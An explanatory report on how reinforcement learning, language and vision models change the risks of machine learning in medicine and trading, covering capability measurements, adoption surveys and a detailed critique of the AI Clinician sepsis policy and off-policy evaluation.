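# Whether advances in reinforcement learning, language and vision models are changing the risks of machine learning in healthcare and trading

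## What are these techniques, and what would count as a change in risk?

Machine learning programs derive their behaviour from data instead of following instructions that a programmer wrote. Hospitals have used machine learning for years to flag abnormal scans and estimate which patients are likely to deteriorate. Trading firms use it to forecast prices and split up large orders. Three kinds of machine learning have advanced quickly: reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a course of action by trial and error; language models, which read and write text; and vision models, which interpret images. Whether these advances make medicine and finance safer or more dangerous depends partly on how the systems work and partly on what counts as danger.

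### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system to choose actions by rewarding good results over a sequence of decisions. *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (2025), a paper on automated theorem proving, summarizes the standard formulation. At each discrete time step, the system observes the *state* of its environment and picks one of the available *actions*. One step later, it receives a numerical *reward* and moves to a new state. The same action in the same state can, by chance, lead to different results. The system picks actions according to its *policy*, which gives the probability of choosing each action in each state.

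Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the rewards added up over time. For tasks with no natural end, *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the return as the discounted sum of future rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one.

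Suppose a program recommends a treatment every four hours for an intensive-care patient with dangerously low blood pressure. The state is the patient's latest measurements, and the actions are doses of fluid and of drugs that narrow the blood vessels. The designers award 1 point for restoring the pressure immediately and 10 points if the patient is alive five steps later. A large dose restores the pressure immediately but leaves a 70% chance of survival, while a cautious dose earns no immediate points but leaves a 90% chance. With γ at 0.99, the large dose is worth 1 + 0.7 × 10 × 0.99⁵, or about 7.7, and the cautious dose is worth about 8.6, so the best policy is the cautious dose. Changing only γ, to 0.8, reduces these values to about 3.3 and 2.9, which makes the large dose the best policy. These numbers are invented, but someone has to choose the rewards and γ for any medical system that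 learns this way.

A trading program that must sell 100,000 shares within an hour faces a problem of the same form. The state is the number of shares left, the minutes left and buyers' current bids. The action is how many shares to sell in the next minute, and the reward is the cash from the sale. Selling quickly pushes the price down, because the program uses up the best bids first, but selling slowly leaves the remaining shares exposed to price changes for longer. Training finds a balance between the two. The reward counts only the seller's cash, so the program isn't trained to account for the effect of its sales on everyone else's holdings.

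Both examples assume that the state includes every significant detail of the past that bears on the future, which *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* describes as a requirement, but a patient's chart or a list of bids rarely includes all of this. The system also has to learn from experience, because nobody knows the probabilities that link actions to results for a sick patient or a stock market. If those probabilities were known and the states were few enough to list in a table, one could calculate the best policy outright, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a longer overview of the field. In medicine, learning from experience mostly means using past records, a method called offline RL, since no hospital would let a program experiment freely on its patients. Trading firms can at least train the system in a simulator or with small orders.

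### Language and vision models

A language model is a model trained on large amounts of text to read and write language. Developers split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more probable. To produce text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A second phase of training, on sample answers and people's ratings of answers, turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions. The first phase favours likely sentences whether or not they are true, which is one reason a language model can state a wrong drug dose fluently.

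A vision model classifies, measures or describes images. Its input is a grid of numbers recording the brightness or colour of each point in the image. Developers usually train it on images that people have labelled, such as chest X-rays marked as showing pneumonia or not, and adjust the model until its outputs match the labels. The output is typically a probability for each label or, in measuring tasks, an outline around an organ or a tumour. A vision-language model joins an image component to a language model. Developers train it on images paired with text so that it can answer questions about a scan in words. These answers are more informative than a bare probability but harder to score, because an answer can be partly correct, for example about the lung but not the rib.

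These techniques now overlap. Leading language models accept images, and developers train language models with RL. In this training, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, the policy is the model, and the reward comes from a rating or an automatic check of the finished answer. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, found that capability gains increasingly come from this kind of refinement after the initial training.

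Reinforcement learning has helped most where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. In trading, each trade produces a profit or loss within seconds or days, so there is always a number to train on, although luck accounts for much of it. In healthcare, it may take years to learn whether a treatment was right, and no one can observe how the same patient would have done without it.

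The last step in the merger is the agent, a system that takes a series of actions, such as ordering tests or placing trades, to reach a goal. Most agents now consist of a language model and a surrounding program, called a scaffold. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements from a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes the scaffold as supplying tools and managing the loop of interaction. The model writes an instruction, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next instruction. A mistake in the model's text can therefore lead to a mistaken order at a pharmacy or an exchange without a person entering it.

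### How fast, and how steadily, the systems are improving

METR measures progress by the length of task that an agent can complete. Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, run the agent on the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the agent works. In March 2025, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) put the best models' horizon at about 50 minutes and found that it was doubling roughly every seven months. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling about every 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. The 2026 figures come from new and harder tasks, so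 they are not fully comparable with the earlier ones, but horizons are clearly growing.

Those tasks are mostly software work with answers that a computer can check. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment, which METR also tried. METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI systems and judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The newest models are closing some of this gap. METR rated their test designs "borderline above the bar", up from clearly below it a year earlier.

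A 50% success rate would be useless on a hospital ward, but METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. GPT-5, a 2025 model, has a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to whether the agent will succeed at a user's particular task, which may be one it always fails.

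Agents look less capable in workplace data than in test results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code to serve models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used company data to argue that agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, a small fraction of the length the test results imply. Part of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to the task, and a specialist who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. This cannot explain the whole gap, which is more than thirtyfold. Requests in clinics and on trading desks are also often incomplete and missing context, so the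 workplace figures are probably a better guide to those settings than the tests, even though they too come from AI research.

A third kind of evidence is how consistently models handle easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find simple, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly. Their average fell to 85.8% when a family counted as passed only if the model was consistently right across variants and repeated runs. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text.

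The exam overstates how often models fail in ordinary use, because its makers kept only starting questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Kelly (2026) reported in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* that frontier models had also improved significantly on the exam over six months. Even so, small error rates matter a great deal for agents. If an agent is right 97% of the time at each step, and a job takes twenty independent steps with no chance to correct a mistake, the agent finishes only 54% of its jobs without an error.

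### The six parts of a risk profile

Greater speed or accuracy does not necessarily make a system safer, nor does a new kind of failure necessarily make it more dangerous. A technology's *risk profile* is the whole pattern of harm it could cause, and it has six dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Example in medicine | Example in trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of error | How often does the system get it wrong? | Share of fractures that a scan reader misses | Share of orders with the wrong size or price |
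| Severity | How much harm does one error do? | A repeated test, or a death | A few dollars, or a firm's entire capital |
| Scale of use | How many decisions does it touch? | Patients whose care involves the system | Value of the trades it places or informs |
| Correlation | Do failures happen together? | Many hospitals miss the same disease | Many funds sell in the same minute |
| Detectability | Can people notice the error in time? | A false line in a well-written note | A risky position that has so far made money |
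| Reversibility | Can people stop or undo the harm? | A drug already in the bloodstream | A completed sale at a collapsed price |

Likelihood, severity and scale multiply, so halving the error rate while using a system ten times as often produces five times as many errors. Correlation can bunch failures into rare, large events without changing their average number. Detectability determines how long a failure goes on, and reversibility determines how much of the damage remains. An advance can easily improve one dimension and worsen another. For example, a more fluent language model may make fewer mistakes but make them harder to spot.

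Correlation is the least familiar of the six, and tests of general models offer some early evidence on it. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people on psychology experiments, found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from rival companies, tended to succeed and fail on the same experiments, so switching supplier would probably not, by itself, bring the results closer to human judgment. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models in July on 85 visual puzzles that require looking at a picture repeatedly. The models failed together on most of the puzzles, and the best solved only 10.6%, against 96.1% for people. There was little overlap in the puzzles they did solve, which taken alone would suggest weaker correlation. Newer models have come out since, and neither study involved patients or markets, but together they give some reason to doubt that two brands of model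 provide independent opinions.

### Compared with what?

Doctors misread scans and traders mistype orders, so a hospital considering a new system has to choose between that system and present arrangements that are also imperfect. Suppose a program with a 2% error rate reads 10,000 scans a year, while doctors with a 3% error rate read another 90,000. The program makes 200 errors and the doctors make 2,700. If a better program, with a 1% error rate, then takes over all 100,000 scans, machine errors rise fivefold to 1,000, but total errors fall from 2,900 to 1,000. If nobody would otherwise have taken the extra 90,000 scans, there are instead 800 additional errors to weigh against whatever those scans found.

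Comparisons with human performance also depend on which human is chosen. A program that falls short of a leading specialist may still do better than the tired junior doctor who would actually have read the scan at night. Published human scores can also come from very few people; the 96.1% for the visual puzzles above is based on three. In trading, the realistic alternative to a new program is often an older one, because computers that follow fixed rules were placing orders long before language models existed. It is therefore more useful to compare a program that learns to trade with fixed-rule software, whose faults an engineer can usually trace to a particular line of code, than with a human trader. In medicine the alternative is more often a person, perhaps with a simple alarm or a scoring chart.

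A machine can make errors as rarely as a doctor and still be riskier, because its errors may be harder to detect. Hospitals and trading firms designed their double checks around the mistakes people make, and a machine can make different ones. For example, it might solve advanced mathematics problems but miscount coffee mugs, which a person with that ability would rarely do, so colleagues might not think to check for it.

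### Why medicine and trading differ

Most medical errors harm one patient at a time. If a program recommends too much of a drug for one person, other patients are not harmed. The total harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of patients, and many are harmed at once only when something connects their cases, such as a common model or a faulty update. The harm to each patient can be permanent and may take months to discover.

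Trading losses spread through prices. Suppose a program at one fund sells heavily because of an error. The price falls, and everyone else who owns the same shares loses value. Some of these owners have borrowed against their holdings, and they sell too when their lenders demand more security, which pushes the price down further. Firms that never used the faulty program therefore bear part of the cost. But much of what one trader loses, another gains, so the sum of trading losses overstates the damage to society. The social harm lies mainly in failed firms, savers who had to sell when prices were lowest, and markets that temporarily have no buyers.

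Markets and medicine also differ in speed. A market can move from error to crisis in minutes, which leaves little time for a person to step in, although an exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, which a hospital can't do with a disease. Markets also respond to the programs that trade in them. If a policy makes money by spotting a pattern, rivals look for the same pattern, and their trades alter it or wipe it out. The system then faces a market unlike the one in its training data, a problem known as distribution shift. This problem also occurs in medicine when a hospital's patients or equipment change, but diseases don't generally adjust to the program that recommends the treatment. Bacteria that become resistant to an overused antibiotic are an exception.

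## How widely are these systems used in clinics and on trading desks?

Figures on AI use often don't show how much the systems may do without approval. A bank that has only tested a trading agent on old prices can truthfully say it uses AI, and so can one whose software places live orders. Use ranges from research, which relies on past data or simulations and puts no patient or money at risk, to small pilots with real patients or money, to routine use. In routine use, a system may only advise the person who decides, or it may act autonomously, without anyone approving its output.

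### Clinics

Vision models have the clearest official record. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, publishes a list of those that contain AI. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) reports that the list had 1,614 entries after the update of 4 September 2026, 76% of them in radiology. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) put the total at just over 1,300 the previous December, including 1,039 for medical imaging. The list therefore grew by roughly a fifth in nine months.

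This count covers products that companies may sell, so it is a poor measure of use. One product may read scans in hundreds of hospitals while another is never sold, and a new version of an old product can add an entry. The list also misses most use of language models, because companies don't generally market general-purpose chatbots, or programs that write up consultations, as medical devices.

Most of the imaging products mark a suspicious area, measure an organ or move an urgent scan up the queue, and a radiologist still writes the report. LumineticsCore, one of the landmark products in IntuitionLabs' guide, checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. It gives a result without an eye specialist looking at the images, so an ordinary clinic can use it. The software doesn't treat anyone, but its result determines whether the patient sees a specialist, so a missed case can delay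 treatment.

Doctors also use AI for work that the FDA's list doesn't cover. In an American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,200 US physicians, 66% said they used some form of AI professionally in 2024, up from 38% in 2023. Paperwork, such as visit notes and billing codes, was among the most common uses. The survey covered all kinds of AI and predates the current models, so it gives only a rough idea of how many doctors use language models today.

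Patients use language models widely. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. The figure covers everything from diet tips to chest pain, and it doesn't show how many people acted on an answer without seeing a doctor. This may still be the widest exposure to any of the three techniques in medicine, and often no clinician reviews the model's answer before the patient sees it.

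Nearly all of this use is advisory, but in January 2026 Utah and a company called Doctronic began a pilot in which an AI system renews routine prescriptions for chronic conditions. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and after that the system can renew without a doctor's prior approval. A renewal repeats a treatment that a doctor once chose, which limits the harm from a single error, though the patient's condition may have changed since.

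RL systems that choose treatments don't appear to be in routine use. Researchers have built many, mostly from past records, and tested a few on patients in small trials. RL does reach clinics indirectly, through the language models that doctors and patients consult. Automated insulin pumps adjust a diabetic patient's dose every few minutes without anyone's approval, but commercial pumps generally use control formulas that engineers designed rather than a policy learned through RL.

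### Banks and trading firms

The most detailed recent figures for finance come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, a survey published on 26 October 2026 by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms. It drew responses from 196 firms, including banks, insurers and investment firms. Of these, 105 completed the full questionnaire, which had the detailed questions on agents.

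Of the 196 firms, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. Some of that rise may come from changes in which firms responded. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) had only 118 respondents, and Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that both the questions and the firms changed. The results describe the participants, not the whole sector. Firms with something to report about AI may have been more willing to take part, which would push the figures up.

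Agents are common among the 105 firms that answered in full. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% had deployed them and that a further 14% planned to do so within a year. A firm could report agents with several degrees of autonomy:

| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support a person's decision | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
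| Act, but with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

The 46% is probably a better guide to present exposure than the 2%, which has attracted the most attention but amounts to about two firms. Nearly half of the firms already let software agents act as well as make suggestions, though few of those actions involve moving money. The most widely deployed agents help with office work and programming, and 16% of firms use agents for automated messages to customers. Even including plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to use agents for sensitive activities such as executing trades, starting payments or approving customer outcomes.

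Nine per cent of 105 firms is about nine firms, but their share of the market could be much larger or smaller than 9%. Many respondents, such as insurers, may do little trading, so the proportion among active traders could be higher. AI use is also concentrated in a few firms. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), the top ten respondents accounted for 43% of reported AI systems and 62% of those that firms rated as highly material to their business. If one large dealer let agents handle its orders, the survey figure would rise by about one percentage point, but the effect on the market could be considerable.

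Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission found lower use of agents in its first survey of AI readiness, run in July and August 2026, with 30% of institutions using them in their operations and another 25% piloting them. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* (2026), a Chinese-language report, lists the main uses as finding data, drafting text, writing software, running operational workflows and "some trading-related activities". That last category could include anything from preparing an order form to placing the order. The survey covered 20 large financial institutions and 78 licensed companies affiliated with them, so the results mostly reflect the practices of 20 groups.

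A study by the Hong Kong Institute for Monetary and Financial Research, described in Zhou's (2026) *GenAI adoption in HK finance hits 90pc*, found that 13% of financial institutions had implemented agents and 56% planned to. Its fieldwork began in January, and it was not limited to the largest groups. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* reports that 52% of finance firms in a global University of Cambridge survey were already using agents. Much of that 52% is experimentation, since Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* reports that over half of firms in the survey were experimenting with agents but only about 21% had moved beyond the pilot stage.

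The range from 13% to 80% probably reflects differences in definitions and samples more than real differences between Britain and Hong Kong. For example, a firm that buys a programming assistant for its engineers can report that it has deployed an agent. The survey results are more consistent on the kind of work involved. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), four of the five most common uses of AI among financial firms were in the back office, led by process automation at 79%.

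### Why automated trading is a separate category

The fixed-rule programs that have long placed orders on exchanges use none of the three techniques. A simple one might sell one-sixtieth of an order every minute and pause if the price falls by 1%. No one approves the individual sales, so the program acts autonomously even though it doesn't use machine learning.

Some firms add machine learning to such programs, for example to forecast the price a few seconds ahead. If fixed rules then turn the forecast into orders, the program still doesn't use RL, because the model has learned only to predict prices. An RL program, like the earlier one with 100,000 shares to sell, chooses the size and timing of the sales itself. An agent built on a language model could also read the news, assess the company and decide whether to sell the shares at all.

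The fact that computers place most of the orders in a market wouldn't show how many of the programs use RL or language models. ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), a presentation by the EU's securities regulator, concludes that some firms have introduced AI into algorithmic trading and portfolio management but that uptake remains uneven. Counting all algorithmic trading as AI would greatly overstate how much markets depend on the new techniques.

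Surveys of agents can also undercount trading systems that learn by trial and error, because a firm may not call its execution program an agent. Royal Bank of Canada, for instance, launched an RL execution program called Aiden in 2020. Clients decide what to buy or sell, and Aiden divides the order and times the pieces. There is no good public count of such programs. In the Cambridge survey, finance firms reported wider use of generative AI and agents than of RL. The school suggests this may be because ready-made products from suppliers take less engineering to adopt.

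### What large firms forbid

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't allow AI to decide trades on its own, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in November by 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Large banks and hedge funds have long used automated orders, so the restriction presumably applies only to AI that would choose what to trade. How each firm draws that line is unclear, and a person who approves a hundred machine-written proposals an hour might satisfy such a rule without exercising much judgment.

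JPMorgan strategists have tested AI agents that divide money between stocks and bonds, but said they were wary of handing such decisions to an agent. They built eight agents on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *JPMorgan Builds AI Agents That Beat 60/40 Model in Backtests* reported that, on data from the past two decades, the best agent beat a standard portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds by 0.7 percentage points a year, with smaller swings in value. The models' training data probably covered those two decades, which makes the test easier than investing in an unknown future. The strategists also warned against "in-sample, overly confident answers".

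JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in October that the bank would not let other companies' agents act in customers' accounts, and mentioned the danger of rogue agents in large numbers. Such agents can read some data, such as balances, through approved connections, but they can't send money or pay bills, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). The bank seems less opposed to automatic transfers by software it controls. It has begun a small pilot of its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves money to earn more interest.

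### Private investors

Individuals can use AI for investing without a risk department's approval. Ipsos surveyed 9,993 affluent investors in ten markets for the bank HSBC in January and February 2026, and 72% said they used AI tools for research. Only 12% called AI the biggest influence on their latest investment decision, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore investors leverage AI for research but rely on human advisers*. However, 49% said AI had increased their appetite for calculated risks, so it may affect what people buy even when they don't consider it the deciding factor.

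Few investors seem ready to hand over control. In a Citi survey of 1,053 Hong Kong investors, 77% of those with less than HK$1.5 million under management preferred AI to inform them or recommend actions, and 4% let it manage investments entirely, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong AI adoption hits 92pc* (2026). Some of the 4% may have meant automated investment services that follow fixed rules. Both surveys come from banks that sell human advice, and neither covers people with little to invest, who are perhaps the most likely to rely on a free chatbot.

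### How soon might agents trade by themselves?

People in the industry disagree with some of their regulators about how quickly trading desks will adopt autonomous AI. St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that traders expect to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Bank of England deputy governor Breeden accepted in a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change*, that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. "But that could change quickly," Breeden added, pointing to the rapid growth in the length of software tasks that models can complete.

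Agents' ability to complete longer software tasks is weak evidence about trading, because the traders' objections concern trust and relationships, which better programming doesn't automatically bring. The British survey also supports the traders' view, at least for the coming year, because its 9% figure already includes what firms plan to do. Traders have an interest in believing that they are hard to replace, and officials have reason to prepare for changes that may never come.

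Breeden's point is stronger as a claim about how little warning there might be. Many firms have already done much of the technical work. In the SFC's survey, 90% of institutions had connected AI tools to their internal systems. Most agents seem to be kept away from the order book by a management decision, which management can reverse quickly, particularly if a rival starts making money by letting agents trade. Julia Leung, who heads the SFC, already considers it unrealistic for people to review every intermediate step an agent takes, according to The Standard's *SFC to offer additional guidance on agentic AI adoption* (2026). The Bank of England and the FCA have run their survey only every two or three years, so agents could become common on trading desks between surveys.

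Autonomous use is still narrow. The table shows the most autonomy documented for each technique in real use, excluding tests on past data.

| Technique | Medicine | Trading and investment |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | **Small trials:** a few systems have recommended treatments to real patients; no documented routine use | **Limited action:** Aiden divides and times orders that clients have already chosen |
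| Language models and agents | **Action in a pilot:** Utah's system renews existing prescriptions, at first with doctors checking | **Mostly advice:** research and decision support; some trading-related tasks in Hong Kong, with unclear autonomy |
| Vision models | **Limited action:** LumineticsCore gives a screening result without a specialist reading the images | **Advice:** satellite images, such as pictures of shops' car parks, help analysts estimate sales |
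| Fixed rules or formulas, for comparison | **Routine action:** insulin pumps adjust doses every few minutes | **Routine action:** execution programs place orders without approval for each one |

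## Can reinforcement learning choose treatments safely?

Sepsis, a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure, has become the standard test case for RL in medicine. Doctors in intensive care give these patients fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow blood vessels, to keep their blood pressure up. Too little of either can deprive the organs of blood, but too much fluid can collect in the tissues and damage the organs. The right balance is uncertain, and doctors have to reconsider it every few hours. In tests on past patient records, RL programs have outperformed doctors by wide margins, but the margins have tended to shrink under closer examination.

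### How the AI Clinician learned to treat sepsis

The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The team trained it on 80% of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. They divided each patient's record, covering up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis, into four-hour steps and took 48 variables from each step, including age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering program grouped similar steps into 750 states, and the AI Clinician recommends the same treatment for every patient in a given state.

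Each action combined a dose of fluid with a dose of vasopressors. The team divided the doses of each into five levels, from none to the largest quarter of the doses that doctors had given, which made 25 combinations. The reward was 100 points at the end of the record if the patient survived and minus 100 if the patient died, with no reward before then. A discount factor of 0.99 made a late death count almost as much as an early one.

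Next, the team counted how often patients in each state moved to every other state after each action, and converted the counts into probabilities. They dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the AI Clinician would choose only among treatments that doctors gave fairly often. They then used the probabilities to calculate the best policy by policy iteration. This method starts with a random policy, works out the expected reward from every state, switches to a better action wherever one exists, and repeats until no switch helps.

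The team built 500 versions from different samples of the data and kept the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence limit. On 79,073 admissions to other US hospitals, the chosen version had a median estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. It would have given less fluid on average than the doctors did, and vasopressors 30% of the time rather than 17%. Patients whose doses were closest to its recommendations had the lowest death rate.

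These values imply a very large benefit. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give a rough formula that links a policy's value V to its death rate m, for patients who stay T steps:

V ≈ γᵀ × 100 × (1 − 2m)

With γ at 0.99 and T at 14, about the average in the Boston data, the doctors' 56.9 corresponds to a death rate of about 17%, close to the 16.4% of patients who died in the test hospitals. The AI Clinician's 84.5 corresponds to less than 2%, or about 8% without discounting. Its creators never predicted a fall of that size, and wrote that even a small percentage reduction would save tens of thousands of lives a year. The estimate is so favourable that its method needs checking before anyone credits the policy.

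### Judging a policy that nobody has followed

No doctor had treated patients by the AI Clinician's policy, so the team had to estimate its results from patients whom doctors had treated in their own way. This is off-policy evaluation. A common technique, importance sampling, gives most weight to the patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy. Its basic form is:

V = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N R_N) / N

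N is the number of patients, R is the total reward from one patient's record, and w is that patient's weight. The weight is the product of one ratio for each decision in the record. Each ratio is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action, divided by the probability that doctors would choose it.

If the new policy always recommends one action, and doctors choose that action half the time at each of 10 steps, about 1 patient record in 1,024 will match the policy throughout. Each matching record has a ratio of 1/0.5, or 2, at every step, which gives it a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Records that depart from the policy even once have a weight of zero, so 10,000 patients yield about 10 usable records.

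If survival scores 1, death scores 0, and eight of those 10 patients lived, the estimated survival rate is 8 × 1,024 / 10,000, or 82%. One more death would lower it to 72%. If 11 patients had happened to match and 10 had lived, the estimate would have been an impossible 102%.

The AI Clinician's team used a weighted version, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N. This keeps the estimate within the range of possible values, but it still depends on the same few patients. They also softened the policy for the evaluation to choose its preferred action 99% of the time and the other 24 actions 1% of the time in total, so no record has a weight of exactly zero. But if the 24 actions share that 1% equally, a single disagreement typically cuts a patient's weight by a factor of more than 2,000.

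Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's creators, measured the problem on Boston sepsis records. They trained a similar policy and evaluated it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 had a weight above zero. These patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps instead of 13, because the policy has fewer chances to disagree with the doctors during a short stay. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

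The estimate is noisy because the sample is small, and it is also biased by which patients are in the sample. In one comparison, the weighted method ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all the others, including the doctors' own. The only patients whose treatment matched that policy were those whom doctors had judged well enough to go without.

The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the AI Clinician's is also weak evidence. Plots of mortality against the difference between the actual and recommended doses show a U-shape, with the fewest deaths where the two match. Gottesman and colleagues got the same U-shape when they replaced the AI's recommendations with random doses or with no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses were tiny on the scale of the plot, so the difference mostly reflected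 how ill the patient was.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that, in the AI Clinician's own published results, giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors' decisions. They built their own version from 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments. In the one patient's case they showed, blood pressure was often below the recommended minimum for about 15 hours, and their version advised no treatment during that time.

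They blamed the evaluation, the reward based only on survival, and the division of patient records into four-hour steps. Vasopressors raise blood pressure almost at once, so if a patient's pressure collapses and the drug restores it within the same four hours, the averaged record shows a patient with normal pressure who received a vasopressor. A program could learn from this to give the drug to people who don't need it.

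Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the system was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready as a medical device". They objected that their critics had used a different model, a narrower group of patients and a single hand-picked example. They also defended the survival reward, because treatments that improved short-term measurements had worsened survival in several trials.

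The reply is persuasive about the single patient, because the critics had not run the AI Clinician and the example therefore shows little about it. The reply is less persuasive about the scores. Komorowski and colleagues explained that the no-drug policy scored well because the method evaluates it only on the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician doesn't benefit in the same way, since it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. That rules out the simplest form of the bias, but a policy can still score better if its recommendations match doctors' treatment mainly in the easier cases.

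They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the treatment decisions in the training data matched the recommended action. This shows that the individual actions were not very rare, but a full course of recommended treatment still could be. If doctors chose the recommended action 5% of the time at each of 10 steps, only about one patient in 10 trillion would receive it at every step.

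### Mistaking severity for the effect of treatment

Larger databases would not remove confounding, which occurs when something influences both the treatment and the outcome, so that a difference between patients looks like an effect of the treatment. For example, a doctor may hold back fluid because the patient's lungs sound wet, and if nobody records that detail, no calculation can adjust for it. Details that are recorded can also be lost when a program compresses them into states. Gottesman and colleagues grouped the same records into 100 states several times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The resulting policies agreed with the first one on just 26% of treatment choices.

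Confounding can also enter through the reward. Rhee (2026) showed this in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, using the records of 44,894 stroke patients at 20 Korean hospitals. Rhee trained programs to choose among six treatment options, mostly combinations of clot-preventing drugs and statins, once soon after the stroke and again at discharge. The reward depended mainly on the patient's disability three months later. Importance sampling was useless because the effective sample was 0.21% of the records. Rhee instead used fitted Q-evaluation, in which a second model learns to predict the total reward if the new policy takes over from a given state. This method uses every record, but its predictions can be poor where doctors rarely did what the policy recommends.

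With a reward that also penalised early deterioration, the learned policy beat the doctors by 0.0101, a difference that chance alone would very rarely produce (p = 0.0002). It also passed a standard check for unrecorded confounders. However, stroke severity on arrival largely determines later disability. A model using only pre-treatment information accounted for 70% of the variation in the disability score.

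Rhee subtracted this predicted score from the actual one, so that the policy was credited only when patients did better than expected, and adjusted the penalty for deterioration in the same way. The gain fell to 0.0025, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.291). When the outcome was disability after one year, the adjustment turned an apparent gain of 0.0133 into a loss of 0.0004.

Even the unadjusted gain of 0.0101 was only about 6% of the smallest change that specialists consider important to patients. The adjustment may have removed some real benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's cautious estimate, but the gain would still be very small with that benefit restored. The result doesn't rule out benefits elsewhere, because these hospitals followed treatment guidelines closely and had little to improve. But it casts doubt on other studies that use an unadjusted outcome as the reward, including the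 AI Clinician, which rewarded survival without adjusting for how ill the patient was at the start.

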